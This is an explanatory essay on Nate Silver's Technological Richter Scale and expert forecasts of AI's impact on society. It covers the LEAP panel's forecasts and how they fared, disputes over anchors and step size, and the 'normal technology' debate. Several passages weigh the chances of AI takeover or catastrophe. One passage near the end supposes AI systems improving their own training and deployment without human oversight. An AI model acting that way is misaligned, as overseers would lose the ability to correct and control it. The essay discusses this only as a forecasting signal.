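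The panel's experts saw a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). That 2% is far below the 11% probability of level 10, so most of that 11% seems to belong to futures without mass death. Some of those could still be bad, for instance if people lost control of their future without a fight.

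### The panel's record on questions with answers

The Richter question will never have a correct answer, so we can judge the panel only by its forecasts on other questions. Several of those questions now have answers, and the panel's forecasts about AI's abilities were mostly too low.

The clearest example concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gathered forecasts from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One doubter cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

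On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The proof is a library of about 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and two organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

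LEAP's question might take longer to resolve because it depends on reports from Clay. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reported that Clay called the proof historic but is withholding the prize money until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it. The forecasters should still be judged by the proof itself.

The experts gave success by 2040 a 60% chance, which one event cannot refute, but they got the timing wrong. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts' median forecast scores a good 0.16 for 2040, but 0.64 for 2030 and 0.81 for 2027.

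The LEAP experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The best model had solved 19% of them when LEAP asked, and the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, who is on the panel, expected faster progress than most but had predicted only 32% for the end of 2026.

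The panel's forecasts still lagged AI progress in spring 2026, when it raised its Richter forecasts. In the same survey, the experts predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

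Before LEAP, the institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Murphy and colleagues note that both groups had significantly underestimated AI progress.

Raising every forecast of social impact by the same amount would be a mistake, because the misses Todd lists get smaller as the questions move from what AI can do to what it has changed. AI passed the FrontierMath forecast more than four years early. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The panellists who wrote about bottlenecks would have predicted this pattern, but it would also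 fit the early years of a technology that later becomes a 9.

How much someone should revise a forecast therefore depends on the reasons behind it. A panellist who gave low odds to a 9 or 10 because they expected AI's abilities to level off soon now has much less reason for those odds. Other panellists may have expected regulation, energy supply and slow-moving institutions to hold AI back. That reasoning is weakened much less, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't shorten clinical trials. Even a modest revision at the top of the scale can greatly change the expected impact. If the experts moved five percentage points of probability from level 8 to level 10, their mean level would rise by only 0.1, but their expected impact would rise by more than a third, from 13.8 to 18.7.

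## How ratings go wrong and what corrects them

Reviewers of *On the Edge* found little fault with the scale. Zvi, in *Book Review*, loved it because it showed that many arguments about AI's existential risk are really about how much AI will matter. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) also praised it for describing what people disagree about. A hostile review in The Point (2024) attacked Silver's habit of putting numbers on everything but did not mention the scale. Most of the scale's problems appear only when people use it to rate something.

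### Disputed anchors

Silver rates blockchain above the microwave oven, but Zvi's polls and dollar estimates put it below. The dollar estimates, $4.5 trillion of time saved by microwaves and $2 trillion for all cryptocurrencies, differ by about a third of a level. But Zvi thinks the microwave's other benefits are worth several times the saved time. He also thinks the $2 trillion is too high, partly because about a tenth of it is probably in bitcoins that nobody can access. Tripling the microwave figure and cutting the cryptocurrency figure by a tenth widens the gap to nearly 0.9 of a level.

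Silver may have had blockchain's future impact in mind when he rated it a 7. A commenter on Zvi's post argued that blockchain will do nothing until most economically significant people can use it easily and cheaply, and will then do a lot. If Silver's 7 is a forecast and Zvi's 6 describes the impact so far, both could be right.

The dispute over credit cards matters more for AI. Silver puts them in the low 7s, while Zvi thinks they and mobile phones could plausibly be 8s. A rating of 7.7 for generative AI means it has had four times the impact of credit cards if they are a 7.1, but only half if they are an 8. The technologies used as anchors for a level can also differ in impact. In Zvi's polls, electricity easily beat the internet and the car, although Silver gives all three an 8.

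Raters can make their ratings less dependent on disputed anchors by stating the comparison along with the number. "Slightly less than social media, about half the internet" is still informative to a reader who disagrees with Silver's rating of credit cards. Raters can also leave out one anchor at a time and check whether the rating changes.

Another commenter proposed a leaderboard that would rank technologies by Elo, the system that rates chess players by who beats whom. Thousands of votes on pairs of inventions would give a more reliable order than one author's judgment, but they wouldn't show how much more impact one invention had than another. A 400-point lead in Elo corresponds to odds of ten to one, and voters might prefer electricity to the microwave by that margin whether electricity had 20 times the microwave's impact or 2,000 times.

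### Tenfold steps that nobody has measured

Silver defines an 8 as having ten times the impact of a 7, but he doesn't say what quantity is ten times as large. Seismologists can measure the height of a wave with an instrument, but no instrument measures impact on society. Money, lives saved and hours of use would all give different ratios. The levels may therefore only rank inventions by impact, without showing how much they differ.

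The size of the steps between levels makes a big difference to some calculations. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' 2026 probabilities in LEAP imply an expected impact 13.8 times that of a level 8 technology, with 80% of it coming from level 10. If each level has only three times the impact of the one below, the same probabilities imply 2.2 times, with 46% coming from level 10. The experts' mean level also depends on the spacing, but their probability that AI reaches at least level 8 is 70% whatever the spacing.

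Forecasters should therefore first give the probability of reaching at least a given level. If they also give an expected impact, they should repeat the calculation with a smaller step between levels to show how much the result depends on the step size.

Two general criticisms of forecasting apply to the TRS, though neither was written about it. The review in The Point argued that assigning numbers to the future makes the unknown feel known. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, complained that charts and numbers give predictions of an AI apocalypse an "illusory objectivity". A mean level of 8.06 does look more like a measurement than it is. But the usual alternative is a phrase like "AI will be huge", which makes the same guess less explicit and harder to dispute.

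### Does history fit the rarity rule?

The rarity rule is easier to test because we can count inventions. Its rates for levels 8, 9 and 10 add up to 0.0111 inventions a year, or 1.6 over the 146 years since 1880.

Silver names electricity, cars, the internet and nuclear weapons from this period. If such inventions arrived at random at the predicted rate, there would be four or more about 8% of the time, so these four alone don't refute the rule. But Silver gave them only as examples, and adding the computer, antibiotics, synthetic fertiliser and the aeroplane brings the count to eight. The chance of eight or more is about one in 3,500.

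Economic historians' lists support the same conclusion. They call a technology "general-purpose" if it has many uses and affects much of the economy. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) draws on this literature to list eight since 1770: steam power, factories, railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, the computer and the internet. If all eight should be rated at least 8, the rule is wrong by a factor of nearly three.

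The usual reply is that invention has sped up, and Silver's own 9s support it. Agriculture, the wheel and the printing press came thousands of years apart, but the atomic bomb came only about five centuries after the printing press. A single rate for the past twelve thousand years will therefore be too low for the industrial era. However, on the list of eight general-purpose technologies, the pace rose with the Industrial Revolution and has been steady since. Three date from 1770 to 1860 and five from the years since, about three per century in both periods.

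Silver's wording also allows for several 8s in a century, because he calls an 8 "a candidate for technology of the century". If we allow three inventions at each level instead of one, the rule gives about five at level 8 or above since 1880, which is much closer to the count.

For modern technologies, an 8 means one of about three per century. Someone who expects AI to be an 8 isn't claiming that it will be the most important invention of the 21st century. Silver names only one example of a 9 from the past five hundred years, which is too few to estimate a rate.

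### What an invention did and what it could do

Silver gives nuclear weapons a 9 mainly for the destruction they could cause but haven't yet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use nuclear weapons as an example of the lowest of their three levels of transformation, below electricity, because the weapons mainly changed warfare and international relations. A commenter on Zvi's post went further, asking whether any conflict of the past quarter-century would have gone differently without them.

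If the destruction of humanity is a 10, it has ten times the impact of a 9, so a 10% chance of it has the same expected impact as a 9. Silver's rating of nuclear weapons is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks they had about a one in ten chance of ending humanity, or slightly less if their effects so far also count.

The same rule greatly raises AI's rating. In January 2025 Silver put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10%. If that catastrophe would be a 10, the risk counts for between five and ten 8s. Generative AI's impact so far, rated 7.7, adds half an 8. The total is between 8.7 and 9.0, so AI already ranks close to nuclear weapons. Two raters who agree on the facts could therefore rate AI today at 7.7 and 9.0 if only one of them counts the risk.

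The expected-value rule includes a nuclear war that never happened in the impact of nuclear weapons. Silver could answer that a risk has effects before anything goes wrong. Governments have spent fortunes on arsenals, treaties and shelters because of what nuclear weapons might do. But those effects have already happened, so they belong to the impact so far.

It also makes the rating depend on one of the most disputed numbers in the field. LEAP's experts saw a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2050. Using their figure in place of Silver's gives 8.4, even if we generously count such a disaster as a 10. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities of existential risk from AI "pseudo-quantification" and too unreliable to inform policy.

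The solution is to rate impact so far separately from potential impact, and to express risk as probabilities. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that AI will be an 8 in 2040 and a 10% chance that it will have taken over, which would make it a 10. Under the rule Silver uses for nuclear weapons, she should rate AI a 9, although she doesn't expect a 9 in either case. Assigning 90% to level 8 and 10% to level 10 describes her view correctly.

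### One invention or many

Ratings often compare things of different breadth. "The atomic bomb" is one device, "electricity" covers everything from light bulbs to telephones, and "the Industrial Revolution" covers a whole economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that any single technology has caused a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies. They note that AI may itself be a cluster, since the same methods have produced language processing, computer vision and robots that learn. The "Richter 10.0 AI" in Second Thoughts is broader still, because it includes new materials.

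Some of Silver's anchors also overlap. He rates social media a high 7 and the internet, which it runs on, an 8. If the ratings are 7.8 and 8.0, social media accounts for 63% of the internet's impact, which leaves 37% for email, search, online shopping and everything else. Either social media is rated too high or the internet should be rated well above 8.0. At 8.5, the internet would have five times the impact of social media, which is easier to believe.

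The scale is logarithmic, though, which limits these errors. Combining several equally important inventions adds the logarithm of their number to the level, so two rank 0.3 higher than one, and five rank 0.7 higher. A rater who leaves out half of what AI does will be only 0.3 too low. Reaching a 10 by bundling alone would take a hundred separate inventions rated 8.

A rater should still choose a comparison of similar breadth. Chatbots compare well with the web, and a robot economy with the Industrial Revolution.

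### Can AI stop at 9?

Zvi doubts that AI could stay at level 9 and has considered an 11. He also raises the possibility of condensing the lower levels to make room at the top. The lower half of the scale covers inventions no more important than a popular snack, while level 10 covers both human extinction and a comfortable life among helpful robots.

Bayesian Investor, who expects AI to pass 9.5 in a decade or so, goes further and writes that "approximately nobody" thinks AI will end up between 8.5 and 9.5 in the next few decades. He says sceptics expect at most an 8, while people who worry about AI expect something like a 10. If he is right, the scale reduces to a yes-or-no question. But LEAP's experts gave level 9 an average probability of 24% in 2026, more than twice what they gave level 10. Some of them may only have been hedging between an 8 and a 10, but the gap he describes seems to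 fit the public argument about AI better than expert opinion.

The gap also depends on there being a threshold beyond which AI soon leads to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their May 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone" that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If so, AI could rise through the 8s over several decades and reach a 9 without anything dramatic happening at that point.

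### AI as a normal technology

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) describes Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view as grouping AI with electricity, the car and the internet, all of which Silver rates an 8.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own pace, and adoption is usually slow. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around electric power. Similarly, a better AI model doesn't automatically shorten the time a hospital needs to change its procedures.

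They have kept to this view as AI has improved. In September 2025 they announced in their newsletter, Normal Tech, that they were expanding the essay into a book for publication in 2027. In June 2026 they argued that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. Their most recent listed essay, from August, used two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This matters for the scale because AI that improves itself is one of the main routes to a 10. Two case studies are limited evidence, however, and a claim about what AI can't yet do can go out of date quickly. Three months later, Anthropic's model Claude and a mathematician at the company proved the Riemann hypothesis, although this differs from open-ended research because a proof has a definite end that a computer can check.

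The best reply to the argument about slow adoption is that a sufficiently capable AI could redesign a factory, which electricity could not. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues that such an AI could connect itself to a company's systems and plan the training of its staff. It accepts that regulation is a very strong reason to expect delay, but notes that regulation has held up Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years. This reply works well against anyone who expects slow adoption even of AI that can do nearly every job, but less well for the AI of 2026, which still needs people to do much of the work of putting it to use. Another rebuttal, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, but that has no bearing on whether it is true.

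A single rating doesn't show how fast the change comes, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about speed. Both could rate AI's eventual impact 8.5 and still expect very different things by 2035. An 8 that arrives in ten years would be much harder on workers and schools than one that takes fifty. Raters can show the pace by giving several dated ratings, such as 8.0 for 2030, 8.3 for 2040 and 8.6 for 2060.

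*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests five tests for whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies. Two are especially useful here: whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight, and whether labour markets, education and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. If AI systems improved themselves in this way and those institutions were overwhelmed, that would be a reason to move probability from level 8 to level 10.

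Makrehchi also argues that history contains no true singularity, only rapid changes that institutions eventually absorbed. This is weak evidence against a 10, because under the rarity rule there is about a 59% chance that the 5,200 years since the invention of writing would contain no 10s.

### Definitions tied to something observable

Other writers have tried to define a large impact from AI without a ten-level scale. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is a 9 or above on the TRS. This definition has one threshold, so a forecaster needs to give only one probability. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that nobody has said what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like, so checking whether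 AI meets the definition is no easier than checking whether it rates a 9.

Their own proposal has three levels, all of which require practically irreversible change, meaning change that even a motivated group could not undo with the knowledge and resources available. Narrowly transformative AI causes such change mainly in one area, such as warfare. Transformative AI affects most important parts of life, as electricity did, and a key sign of it is a rise in productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI also causes extreme shifts in measures of human progress and well-being, or reverses trends that had seemed irreversible.

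This proposal separates how many areas of life change from how much they change, while Silver combines the two in one number. The distinction explains why nuclear weapons are so hard to place on his scale, since they had an extreme effect on a narrow area. But the proposal's top level covers both another Industrial Revolution and the end of human control, so it can't separate a 9 from a 10. Its definitions also refer to AI with the "potential" to cause each kind of change, so they mix potential with impact so far, as Silver does with nuclear weapons.

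The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used a more concrete test, under which AI significantly transforms society if it replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Statisticians could estimate that share from hours or wages. They would first need a fixed list of the work to count, because machines took over most farm labour long ago and people moved to other jobs. The test also misses effects of AI that don't show up in employment, such as a new weapon.

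| Measure | Closest TRS level | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's transformative AI | 9 or above | One threshold, so one probability | No agreed way to check it |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels | Roughly 8 and 9 for the upper two | Separates breadth from extremity | Cannot separate a 9 from a 10 |
| Half of economically useful work | No fixed level, perhaps 9 | A share that people can estimate | Ignores effects outside work |
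| TRS | 1 to 10 | Compares AI with familiar inventions | No measured quantity |

A forecaster can combine the TRS with one of these tests. For example, someone who gives AI a 40% chance of being a 9 by 2040 could also give a 30% chance that, by then, AI will do at least half of the paid work that people did in 2026. The first forecast conveys the size of the expected change, but people could easily disagree in 2040 about whether it came true. The second adds a prediction that other people can score.
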